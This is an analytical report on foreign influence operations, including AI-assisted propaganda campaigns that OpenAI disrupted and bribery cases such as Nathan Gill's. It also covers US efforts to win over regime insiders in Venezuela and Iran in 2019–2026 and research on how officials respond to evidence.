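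Chinese operators who used ChatGPT did no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, one of which wrote comments about the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached a significant audience. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Controlled experiments have found that AI can change opinions in conversation, but the participants had already agreed to talk, while a foreign campaign has to attract an audience first.

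### What Nathan Gill sold

In November 2025 a London judge sentenced Nathan Gill to ten and a half years in prison after he pleaded guilty to eight counts of bribery. Gill had represented Wales in the European Parliament and later led Reform UK in Wales. According to the judge's remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *R v Nathan Gill* (2025), Oleg Voloshyn, a pro-Russian former member of Ukraine's parliament, arranged the payments. The money came from Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician and close friend of Vladimir Putin. Medvedchuk's associate owned the television channel 112 Ukraine.

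| Date | What Gill did or agreed to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Read out Voloshyn's script in Parliament, criticising Ukraine's treatment of the press | Paid, sum not stated |
| February 2019 | Defended Medvedchuk on 112 Ukraine and brought in four other members | 5,000 euros promised |
| March 2019 | Spoke in a debate on Kazakhstan in order to comment on Ukraine's election, then arranged comments from five members | 5,000 euros and $2,000 |
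| May 2019 | Criticised the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on television | 2,000 euros offered |
| May and June 2019 | Agreed to invite party colleagues to hear Medvedchuk's peace plan | Voloshyn mentioned $13,000 that he owed and 4,000 euros that he was bringing |
| July 2019 | Submitted a written question about an attack on 112 Ukraine and sought praise for another pro-Russian channel | "Compensation", sum not stated |

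British police put the total at about £40,000, according to Newsday (2025). Gill's guilty plea and the messages on his phone establish what he agreed to do and for whom, but the judge said there was no evidence that the other members knew about the money. Gill told Voloshyn that one of them, a German, would not need a reward. Medvedchuk could evidently get some of what he wanted without paying for it, and Gill was useful partly because he knew whom to ask.

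The judge placed the harm in the most serious category because Gill had damaged Parliament's integrity and public trust in it. She named no vote or policy that he had changed, and the charges did not require her to. He was one of 751 members in a chamber with limited power over foreign policy. Gill sold speeches and introductions, unlike Julius Steiner, whose abstention in Bonn in 1972 helped keep a chancellor in office.

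The speeches seem to have been aimed at viewers in Ukraine. 112 Ukraine broadcast Gill's February interview under a headline saying that several members of the European Parliament had condemned the case against Medvedchuk, though he was the only one who appeared. Medvedchuk's party came second in the July 2019 election with 13 per cent of the vote, but Zelensky's won a parliamentary majority, and in 2021 Zelensky took 112 Ukraine off the air. Medvedchuk, who paid for the endorsements, was also pleased with them. According to Voloshyn, he had been boasting to friends about the kind words from Brussels.

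In July 2024 a New York jury convicted Senator Robert Menendez, who had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, of taking bribes and acting as an agent of Egypt. The chair of that committee can hold up arms sales, which made Menendez close to a pivotal actor. Prosecutors said he had secretly helped Egypt write a letter asking other senators to release $300 million in aid. But the jury did not have to decide whether Egypt received anything it would otherwise have been refused, and the United States had been arming Egypt for decades.

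### Voice of Europe and the Canadian inquiry

In March 2024, the Czech government imposed sanctions on Medvedchuk and on Voice of Europe, a Prague news website that published interviews with European politicians. Czech intelligence believed he had used it to spread Russian messages and to pay politicians before that June's European elections. Belgium's prime minister said Russia had approached members of the European Parliament and paid some of them. The European Union added its own sanctions in May.

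The sanctions show that governments found the intelligence convincing, but they do not meet the standard of a criminal trial, and the public has seen little of the evidence. Czech newspapers reported that one recording implicated Petr Bystron, a member of the German parliament for the far-right AfD, in accepting cash. He denied taking any. The Bundestag lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could search his offices, but this did not prove that he had been paid. He won a seat in the European Parliament that June. No European decision on Ukraine is known to have changed because of the network.

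Canada examined similar claims more thoroughly. In 2023, after leaks about Chinese interference in the 2019 and 2021 elections, the government appointed the judge Marie-Josée Hogue to lead a public inquiry with access to secret intelligence. She concluded that interference had not changed which party formed the government, though it might have affected the results in a few districts.

One episode Hogue examined was the 2019 contest to choose the Liberal candidate for Don Valley North, a safe Liberal district in Toronto. Party rules let non-citizen residents vote. Some intelligence suggested that people acting for the Chinese consulate had arranged for a busload of foreign students to support Han Dong, who won the nomination and then the seat. Dong denied any wrongdoing, and Hogue could not establish exactly what happened. She still thought the vulnerability was serious, because in a safe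 district a small number of party members can in effect choose the member of Parliament.

In June 2024 a committee of Canadian parliamentarians with security clearance reported that some of their colleagues were wittingly or half-wittingly helping foreign states. Hogue read the underlying intelligence and found some troubling conduct, but no evidence that parliamentarians were conspiring with foreign states against Canada. She thought the committee had sometimes been more definite than the intelligence justified. In her final report, in January 2025, she said she knew of no federal law, regulation or policy that had changed because of foreign interference.

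Exposure of these operations changed policy to the disadvantage of the states behind them. In June 2024, Canada's Parliament passed a law that created new offences and a register of people working for foreign governments.

As in the Cold War, the insider operations produced results, such as Gill's speeches, that are easier to check than those of the public campaigns. But there is no well-documented case of either kind changing a policy. Most of the insiders in the European and Canadian cases could not have changed one by themselves.

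### Institutes and journalists who were not what they seemed

Some operations target people who advise decision-makers or write for them, such as policy analysts, editors and academics. These readers judge a claim partly by its source, so the operators try to supply a respectable one.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned a group of Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia above its Western critics. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work, some with the names of famous scholars attached. AI played little part in the copying, and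 the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site and to remove signs that the writers were Russian.

The borrowed names made the operation easy to expose. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre on foreign malign influence, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the site and that none had heard of it. The institute disputed the press reports in an unsigned statement that did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. Most of the posts reached few people, but Brandt thought the apparatus the operators had built was more notable than its audience.

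A second, more elaborate Russian operation set up a Social Research Center focused on Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that the operators hired local people who interviewed experts and wrote original studies without knowing who employed them. Like many members of Soviet front organisations, these researchers were sincere, which made the deception much harder to spot than a stolen article.

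Lautman recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the same operators also posed as education officials in Peru. They emailed schools in Lima with instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom Russia uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators said that some schools obeyed and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events had appeared in the press and that one had provoked a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

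An Iranian operation used news editors to reach readers it could not have found itself. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write to news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation's comments on social media typically drew fewer than 100 views, likes or replies, many from its own accounts.

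OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers both campaigns. OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale has six categories, from posts that stay within one community on one platform to operations that provoke a policy response or other concrete action.

| Operation | Category | Basis for the rating |
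|---|---|---|
| Iranian comments | 2 | Very little engagement |
| Burke Institute | Low 3 | Several platforms, with some signs of a real audience |
| Iranian articles | 4 | Publication by real news outlets |
| Russian operation in Latin America | 5 | Public comment by politicians in several countries |

OpenAI had not previously reported disrupting a Category 5 operation. But the rating measures how far a message travelled, and a politician who comments on a story may be denouncing it. The ratings can also be wrong. In 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation in Category 3 largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites, but the French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional.

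The operators were also unreliable about their own success. In Latin America, they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for despite having played no part in them, and the Iranian group calculated its social media results misleadingly. Stasi and KGB officers had also exaggerated to their superiors. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports OpenAI's general assessment that AI had made the groups faster and more fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

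### Persuading everyone, or cultivating a few

In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* (October 2026), Anthony Vinci drew on his experience as a CIA officer to argue that influence operations are moving away from insiders. The KGB concentrated on recruiting powerful individuals, he wrote, while AI operators are trying to persuade everyone. A case officer persuades someone over months by listening and adapting. Vinci argued that AI can now do this for anyone in seconds and at little cost, where it once took well-paid teams weeks.

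His account of the KGB omits its campaigns aimed at whole publics, such as the AIDS story. But the trend he describes does not depend on that contrast, and it is consistent with both the autonomous networks of 2026 and Portal Kombat, a Russian-backed network of hundreds of websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Vinci thinks Portal Kombat's real targets are AI models, which then repeat its claims to their users. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, found that chatbots regularly repeated them. If he is right, the models' role is rather like that of the editors who published the Iranian articles, but the models have far more readers.

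The opposite reading is that attentive conversation that takes little human effort is most useful when the other person has power. Intelligence services were contacting officials and experts in large numbers before chatbots existed. Germany's domestic intelligence service said in 2017 that Chinese agents had approached more than 10,000 Germans through LinkedIn, and in 2023 the head of MI5, its British counterpart, put the number for Britain above 20,000. Each contact took someone's time, and AI reduces both that time and the language mistakes.

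There are signs that influence operators use ChatGPT to approach chosen insiders. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese operators who posed as journalists and analysts and used ChatGPT to translate their correspondence. One message, to a US senator, concerned a nomination, though OpenAI could not confirm that it was sent. The operators' advertising also claimed that they could recruit intelligence sources. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) covers a later OpenAI report, which describes messages to American state officials and policy professionals from a group probably based in China. OpenAI found no evidence that any of these people had engaged with the group.

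The evidence on the Chinese company GoLaxy is consistent with targeting either whole publics or chosen insiders. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University reported, based on leaked company documents, that it held profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and other prominent people. According to Vinci's account of their analysis, GoLaxy collected people's social media data, built psychological profiles, and used them to write personalised messages and hold conversations meant to change political opinions. He says it did this in Hong Kong in 2020 and before Taiwan's 2024 election, probably for the Chinese government. GoLaxy denies that it has worked on elections, built psychological profiles or deployed bots.

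GoLaxy's files on members of Congress show an interest in insiders, but the researchers did not report that GoLaxy had approached any of the members. Lobbyists and embassies also keep such files. The conversations in Hong Kong and Taiwan, if they took place as described, were with ordinary citizens.

AI would probably not have saved Medvedchuk much. It could have written Gill's scripts, but these were surely the cheapest part. Voloshyn had met Gill, and he and his wife had ties to a television station that could put Gill on air. Voloshyn also had cash to hand over, and dollars and euros changed hands in Kyiv as late as December 2020. AI is more likely to help at the start, in finding promising people and keeping up a correspondence with many of them, than in closing a deal. A state can also target insiders and the wider public at once, since the same models can write to a senator's office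 and to strangers on X.

### Which operations become known

Counting known cases cannot show which reading is right. Suppose a state runs 20 campaigns against publics and 20 against insiders, and investigators discover half of the public campaigns but only a tenth of the insider ones. They would then know of ten public campaigns and two insider ones. If AI doubled the number of insider campaigns, investigators would know of four, and public campaigns would still seem more than twice as common.

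Detection rates are unknown, but there are reasons to expect a large gap between public campaigns and approaches to officials. A campaign aimed at the public has to be visible, so anyone can collect its posts. OpenAI found the false institutes by reading its users' requests, but it cannot see what operators do with Chinese models on their own computers. The autonomous networks ran on such models. Approaches to officials leave fewer traces, and the people approached may prefer not to mention an offer, whether or not they accepted it.

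Gill's case shows how much can depend on luck. Nearly all the evidence came from his phone, which police took when they stopped him at Manchester Airport in September 2021 on his way to Moscow. He gave them the PIN. In *Ex-MEP bribery jailing*, a statement for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Pia Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025) argued that there were ample signs the affair went beyond him. This may be true and is a reason to investigate further, but it is not evidence against anyone else.

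The known cases could understate or overstate how effective these operations are. Careless operators are easier to catch, so the ones who escaped may have been more effective than those in the record. But courts and companies publicise the cases that seem most serious, and an approach that nobody answered rarely makes news. Detection and prosecution also take time. Nearly seven years passed between Gill's first paid speech and his sentence, so a politician who took a first payment in 2025, after AI-assisted correspondence, might not be sentenced until 2032.

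## Venezuela and Iran: two attempts to split a regime, 2019–2026

The United States tried to win over insiders in Venezuela and Iran who had far more power than Nathan Gill and could be killed for choosing wrongly. Many of the offers were public, so their results are easier to see than those of secret payments. Venezuela's generals rejected one in 2019. In January 2026 American forces seized their president, Nicolás Maduro, and most of his government stayed in office and cooperated. Eight weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, whose government survived months of war without any known defection by a major unit.

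### Guaidó's amnesty and the rising of 30 April 2019

Juan Guaidó led Venezuela's National Assembly, the only branch of the state the opposition controlled. On 23 January 2019 he declared himself interim president, arguing that Nicolás Maduro's re-election was fraudulent, and the United States recognised him the same day. The Assembly promised an amnesty to soldiers and officials who helped restore the constitution, and Guaidó's supporters took copies of it to barracks. The United States said it would consider lifting sanctions on senior officers who changed sides. But Maduro still controlled the courts, the prisons and the army's payroll, so the amnesty could protect defectors only after he lost power.

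In February the opposition tried to bring aid across the Colombian border, and several hundred soldiers and police deserted, mostly alone or in small groups. Some later complained that nobody was paying for their hotels in the border city of Cúcuta, which probably discouraged others from deserting.

Before dawn on 30 April, Guaidó appeared near an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and Leopoldo López, an opposition leader whose guards had let him leave house arrest. Guaidó announced that the end of Maduro's rule had begun. That afternoon John Bolton, the American national security adviser, named three men who he said had promised to help: the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, the chief justice, Maikel Moreno, and the commander of the presidential guard. None of them helped. Padrino condemned the rising on television, and by evening Leopoldo López had taken refuge with foreign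 diplomats. The head of the intelligence service, General Manuel Cristopher Figuera, did break with Maduro and fled the country. The United States lifted its sanctions on him a week later.

According to Figuera, the supreme court was supposed to recognise the Assembly's authority first, which would have given the army a legal reason to abandon Maduro. Moreno hesitated while the officers waited for the judges to act, and Guaidó's small escort showed everyone how few had defected.

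It is also possible that the three men never meant to help. By pretending to join the plot, they could have learned who else was in it. Padrino said publicly that the opposition had tried to buy officers with ridiculous offers, and Maduro kept all three men in their posts for at least two more years. Guaidó's amnesty also could not have protected Padrino or Moreno from American prosecutors, who in March 2020 announced charges of drug trafficking against Padrino and money laundering against Moreno.

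### Maduro's capture and the government that stayed

In 2025 the United States doubled its reward for Maduro's arrest to $50 million and sent warships to the Caribbean. That October the Miami Herald reported that his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, and her brother Jorge, president of the National Assembly, had sent Washington proposals through Qatar for Maduro to step down and for her to take over. Washington reportedly turned them down, and Delcy Rodríguez called the story false.

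On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Caracas with 150 aircraft and flew Maduro and his wife to New York, where he faces drug-trafficking charges. CFR's *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* (2026) reports that Cuba lost 32 officers in the attack. Rodríguez first condemned the attack, then said she would work with the United States. The army publicly backed her, according to *Letette a hivatali esküt Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela ügyvezető elnöke*, Népszava's Hungarian-language report on her swearing-in on 5 January.

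The opposition had won the 2024 presidential election, but the Trump administration said the opposition would struggle to take control from Maduro's loyalists in the military, so the administration worked with the loyalists instead. El Diario NY's *Trump afirma que una transición como la de Venezuela* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that all but two people had kept their jobs. On 3 March he contrasted this with Iraq in 2003. Caraota Digital's *Trump compara a Venezuela con Irak e Irán* reports that he thought the dismissal of soldiers, police and officials there had opened the way for Islamic State.

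Rodríguez has made major concessions to keep her position. Washington now controls Venezuela's finances and important parts of its resources, according to Vanguardia's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela y una ‘transformación democrática’*. In May she handed over Alex Saab, a former minister, for trial in the United States. Her government also passed an amnesty law in February, though unlike Guaidó's it mainly covered people the government had prosecuted. By her own figures, reported in Crónica's *Delcy Rodríguez presenta agenda de reformas para Venezuela* (2026), the law had benefited almost 9,000 people by late October, and more than 1,000 had left prison because of it or other case reviews.

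### Agreement or ultimatum

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that the Rodríguez siblings had assured American and Qatari officials before the raid that they would cooperate once Maduro was gone, but had not agreed to help remove him. In a recording leaked the same month, however, Delcy Rodríguez tells government supporters that the Americans gave her, her brother and the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, fifteen minutes to agree or be killed. Trump also warned her publicly that she could fare worse than Maduro.

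The account of a prior understanding comes from unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to make the operation look well planned or Rodríguez look treacherous. Rodríguez herself is the main source for the account of an ultimatum, but she was speaking to people who might suspect her of betraying Maduro, and claiming coercion was her best defence. The Cuban deaths show that some of the forces around Maduro fought, but they don't show what she knew.

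Both accounts could be true. She may have signalled in the autumn that she would work with whoever removed Maduro, and still have faced a threat on the day of the raid. Such a signal would have committed her to even less than Mir Jafar's agreement before Plassey committed him, since she had no troops to hold back and could have denied everything if the raid had failed. Her initial condemnation of the raid fits either account, because a conspirator would have condemned it too.

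She may not have needed much persuading. Mail.ru's *СМИ* reports that Benjamin Gedan, a former White House official for South America, argued in The Guardian that Venezuela's government was already inclined to cooperate with the United States under Maduro. If he is right, a secret deal or a threat is less necessary to explain her cooperation.

### Immunity or certain death

That winter, Iran's government had faced its most serious protests in years. According to the Washington Institute's *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause*, security forces killed thousands of civilians in January, while Trump urged people to keep protesting and promised help. The war began on 28 February, and a strike that day killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader.

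In his address that night, transcribed by the Miller Center, Trump told the Revolutionary Guards, the regular forces and the police to lay down their weapons and receive "complete immunity", or "face certain death". The Guards exist to protect the Islamic Republic and have their own economic interests. Trump told civilians to stay at home until the bombing ended and then take over the government. He repeated the offer of immunity on 1 March, according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats. Goreja (2026) reported in *US President Trump urges Iran's IRGC to surrender, offers 'full immunity'* that he made it again on 5 March and invited Iranian diplomats to request asylum.

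Trump did not say whom the Guards should surrender to or which crimes the immunity covered. The New York Times pointed out that an air campaign left nobody on the ground to accept a surrender or carry out the promise. It suggested he might only have wanted to spread doubt in the Guards' ranks, according to Vedomosti's *Трамп призвал армию Ирана сдаться или умереть* (2026), a Russian summary. Trump said he hoped the Guards would hand their weapons to the Iranian people. This meant disarming in front of a public that had buried thousands of protesters the month before. Any new Iranian government, not Trump, would then have decided whether to try them.

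Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, ran a website where officials could register their defection. *The Dangers of Defecting*, published in the newsletter Iran War Dispatches, reported in early March that he claimed 20,000 registrations. He had claimed 50,000 the summer before. No outsider has verified either number, and registrations are weak evidence of defection because people can register and stay at work, and Iranian intelligence could submit false registrations. Aslani (2026), in *Reza Pahlavi’s Claims of IRGC Support Challenged in Washington Examiner Analysis*, relays objections to Pahlavi's claims of military support, but was writing for an opposition outlet hostile to him.

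Iran War Dispatches also interviewed Reza Azadikhah, a defector who had worked for the Iranian state for about twenty years and eventually realised that the information he collected went to its intelligence services. One night in 2016, a friend high in the government warned him that he would be arrested in the morning. He took his passport, called a taxi and left without packing. The friend has helped others to escape but thinks he can't leave himself, because the authorities know too much about him. Exile is not always safe. A gunman killed another defector, Masoud Molavi Vardanjani, in Turkey, allegedly on Iranian orders. The most valuable defectors would also have had trouble finding refuge in Canada, an obvious destination, because it bars senior Iranian officials from living there.

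Reports that Iranian forces were failing to turn up for duty came mostly from the government's enemies. In March, Israel's Channel 14 reported many defections in Isfahan and Tabriz, including some above the lower ranks, and blamed cash shortages and poor contact with commanders in Tehran. The Zambian Observer's *Iran’s Security Forces Cracking* repeated this report, and a second article in the same outlet repeated claims by Kayhan London, an exile newspaper, that commanders were executing deserters. Neither article names a unit or a person, or gives a total. Some absence is plausible, but it would not show disloyalty, because troops had good reason to stay away from barracks that American aircraft might bomb.

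### The Guards during and after the war

Trump said he should help choose Iran's next leader, as he had with Rodríguez, and called Khamenei's son Mojtaba unacceptable. Iran's clerical assembly chose Mojtaba within days. He had been badly hurt in the strike that killed his father, and Israeli officials said in August that he had still not been seen, according to Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026).

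Revolutionary Guard commanders filled the gap. Infobae's *La Guardia Revolucionaria concentra el poder político y económico en Irán* (2026), which draws on Reuters and the Associated Press, describes a small wartime circle in which Mojtaba mostly approved what the generals had decided. A Pakistani official who helped mediate said in April that Iran had no single decision-making command. The confusion slowed Iran's replies to American proposals, but no faction is known to have used it to change sides.

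In June the United States and Iran reached a memorandum of understanding. Anyone who had accepted Trump's offer of immunity in March would have deserted a government that the United States was now dealing with. Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026) reported that the exiled opposition was more divided after the war than before it.

By July most senior posts belonged to men who had made their careers in the Guards or the security agencies, and civilians such as President Masoud Pezeshkian had lost influence. Digi24's *Regimul de la Teheran a supraviețuit războiului și este acum mai experimentat* cites a Washington Post report in which officials and experts described the new leadership as younger, more confident and less willing to compromise. *Iran Resistance Units Target IRGC Bases and Regime Symbols in 15 Operations* (Miller, 2026) reports that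 opposition cells attacked bases of the Guards and the Basij, their volunteer militia, in late November, so both forces still had bases then. Miller writes for the opposition, which would have had reason to report it if the bases were gone.

### Why the outcomes differed

There were really three attempts, because the United States tried to turn Venezuela's insiders in 2019 as well as in 2026.

| | Venezuela, 2019 | Venezuela, 2026 | Iran, 2026 |
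|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the offer | Guaidó, with American support | The American government | Trump, while Israel was also attacking |
| What insiders had to do | Turn on a president still in command | Cooperate after his removal | Disarm in the middle of an air war |
| What they could expect to keep | Their freedom, if Maduro fell | Their freedom and usually their posts | Their lives, if the promise held |
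| Where they could go | Colombia or an embassy | They could stay where they were | Nowhere had been arranged |

The middle column shows how little the United States asked of Venezuelan insiders in 2026. None had to act first, because American forces had already removed Maduro. Nor did they have to trust Washington to keep them safe in exile. The vice-president became president, the generals kept their troops, and the Americans needed both to run the country. Nearly all of the regime accepted new terms together, so it never split in the sense of one part turning on another.

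The clearest difference between Venezuela and Iran in 2026 is how the Trump administration treated regime insiders. Officials described their method to the Wall Street Journal as "decapitate and delegate". Reason's *There Was No Delcy Rodríguez in Iran* (2026) argues that they followed it only in Venezuela, where the operation targeted one man. In Iran they threatened everyone in uniform and considered using Kurdish rebels to start an uprising. They also killed possible successors, including some Trump admitted he had in mind. The administration had at first hoped that Ali Larijani, the security council's secretary, might lead a transition, but it decided to kill him after he directed Iran's retaliation. Officials later considered Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former Guards commander, for the role.

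Expectations of victory may have mattered as much. In Caracas the Americans had taken the president from his palace in one night without losing a soldier, and they could plausibly do the same to his successor. Killing Khamenei was an even greater demonstration of force, but it left unclear who would take Tehran. Air campaigns have very rarely brought down a government without ground troops, and the Guards had crushed a national uprising only weeks earlier. Many Guards probably thought the attackers too unlikely to win for any promise of immunity to matter.

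Some observers, including Danny Citrinowicz, who used to follow Iran for Israeli military intelligence, think ideology made a Venezuelan outcome impossible in Iran. *Reason* objects that Maduro also had committed ideological enforcers, and that some Iranian insiders were disillusioned enough to spy for foreign powers. *IRGC Commander Admits Deep Infiltration Across Iran's Regime* (Hamidi, 2026), again from an opposition outlet, reports that a Guards commander admitted in November that enemy agents had penetrated even the Guards. But spying is weak evidence that a man would defect, because defecting means publicly giving up the post, salary and cover that a spy keeps. Ideology also explains little about Venezuela, where much the same ruling party refused an American offer in 2019 and accepted a harsher one in 2026.

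Coup-proofing fits Iran better, since the Guards are a parallel force with a command separate from the regular army's. *Iran after Khamenei* (Parchizadeh, 2026) adds that the government had planned for its leader's violent death since the war with Iraq in the 1980s. *Talk of dissolving IRGC revives debate over Iran's dual military* (Sinaiee, 2026) describes a debate in Iran over whether to merge the two forces, which hardliners treated as an attack on the Guards. Venezuela's precautions helped keep the generals loyal in 2019 but were no use against the American forces that took Maduro in 2026.

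These explanations overlap too much to separate by comparing two countries. Iran was larger and better armed than Venezuela, and its government had just killed thousands of its citizens. The attack on Iran was wider, its insiders had less to gain, and Israel was fighting alongside the United States. Any one of these differences might explain the different outcome. Force accompanied every offer in 2026, so it is impossible to tell how many officials would have cooperated without it, or whether the promises added anything to the threats. The cases also aren't independent, because Trump tried the method in Iran after concluding that it had worked in Venezuela.

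### A new leader and the old regime

Both countries lost their leaders, but the institutions that had kept those leaders in power remained. Iran's Guards became stronger, and in Venezuela the party that had governed since 1999 still controlled the presidency, the legislature and the army. *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (la diaria, 2026) quotes Rodríguez as saying that she comes from the system she is changing and that this helps her change it.

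The United States now wants Rodríguez to give up office. In October an American official set out the steps, summarised in The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). A new supreme court should be in place by the end of the year and a new electoral council soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. However, The Rio Times' *Capriles Backs Machado, Faults Assembly* (2026) reports that the current National Assembly must approve all 32 new judges, and Rodríguez's brother presides over it.

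Under the plan, insiders are therefore expected to take steps that would reduce their own power, and they have an obvious reason to delay because Washington will need them less afterward. Seelke reports in *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy* that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has said sanctions could be used to make them keep their commitments. It is unclear whether he would use sanctions against a government that has given the United States so much oil.

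The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned to Venezuela on 25 October and wants a presidential election in 2027. ABC Color's *Machado agradece a senador de EEUU Bernie Moreno por pedir comicios* (2026) reported on 1 December that Moreno, an American senator, had called for the election to be held in July 2027 and complained that negotiators had failed to agree a timetable for the court and the electoral council. On 3 December, eleven months after Maduro's capture, Venezuela still had no election date.

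## How officials and officers respond to evidence and argument

Experiments can separate the effect of argument from that of the force that accompanied it in Venezuela and Iran, but most use ordinary volunteers because ministers and generals are harder to recruit. The results apply to targeted persuasion only if people in power respond in much the same way.

### The same experiments on elites and the public

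In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a comparison of experiments that researchers had run on both elites and the public. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. For each treatment, such as a change in the details of a scenario, Kertzer compared its effect on the elites with its effect on the public. Of 162 comparisons, 39 showed a statistically significant difference. After he corrected for the differences that so many tests would produce by chance, 19 remained, or 12 per cent of all the comparisons.

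Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed 23 unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, which raised the share in which elites and the public responded differently to 23 per cent. They also found a more serious problem. Most treatments had no clear effect on either group, and two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. Only 28 treatments significantly affected the public, and elites responded differently to 43 per cent of those. Of the 30 that significantly affected elites, the public responded differently to 63 per cent. These numbers are small, and choosing treatments because they strongly affected one group makes a gap between the groups more likely, so the comparison does not show whether elites are easier or harder to persuade.

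Kertzer had firmer evidence about existing beliefs. He compared the foreign policy opinions of American leaders and the American public from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 once he adjusted for demographic differences. In his abstract, as excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps to who belongs to the elite rather than to its expertise. Elites do not seem more high-minded either. In five experiments, the political scientist Curtis Bram found local politicians, state legislators and members of the public about equally willing to entrench their own party in power.

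### Mayors who adopted a policy

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazilian mayors, who have considerable personal control over local schools, sanitation and taxes. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

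After seeing a result, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average. A mayor who had expected a gain of 0.6 standard deviations and then saw a study finding 0.2 would typically settle on about 0.47. Responses varied widely. About 28 per cent of the officials did not change their estimate, 15 per cent moved away from the finding and 13 per cent overshot it, though some of this reflects rounding. The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, and showed no general tendency to favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

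The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the control group 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the likelihood by about 10 percentage points, but because most of the invited mayors stayed away, an invitation raised it by only about 4 points, or some 33 extra municipalities for 881 invitations.

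Few experiments have followed persuasion through to a government's decision, so this result deserves weight. But Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to adopt and not obviously sensitive. A federation of municipalities that the mayors trusted hosted the session, so the mayors may have been responding more to the source than to the evidence. A bare recommendation from the same people might have worked as well.

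### Unwelcome results

Ministers usually hear about research from their staff. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people at or around development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level officials, the kind who brief ministers. The rest were researchers and aid agency staff. The participants estimated how much cash payments or free school meals would raise school enrolment, then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had predicted.

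The policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than the researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about them. People in all the groups tended to change their views more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies, someone with these biases would think a programme about 9 per cent more effective than a perfectly consistent reasoner would. They found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, researchers and a separate sample of online workers, but with only about 80 policymakers, they could have missed a moderate difference.

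Danish political parties disagree about whether private firms should provide public services, a more divisive question than reminder letters or school meals. Researchers used this question to test local politicians. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take a survey, and 954 responded. Some saw figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, and others saw similar figures for road maintenance. The better provider satisfied 84 per cent of people and the worse one 75 per cent, but the councillors had to work this out from the raw numbers.

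| What the councillors saw | Share who identified the better provider |
|---|---|
| Providers labelled only A and B | 73–77% |
| Public and private providers, with a result that strongly suited their politics | 84–98% |
| Public and private providers, with a result that strongly offended their politics | 38–61% |

The councillors could do the arithmetic, as the first row shows, but many got it wrong when they disliked the answer. Some may have drawn on what they already knew about schools, and wrong answers had no consequences. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a similar bias.

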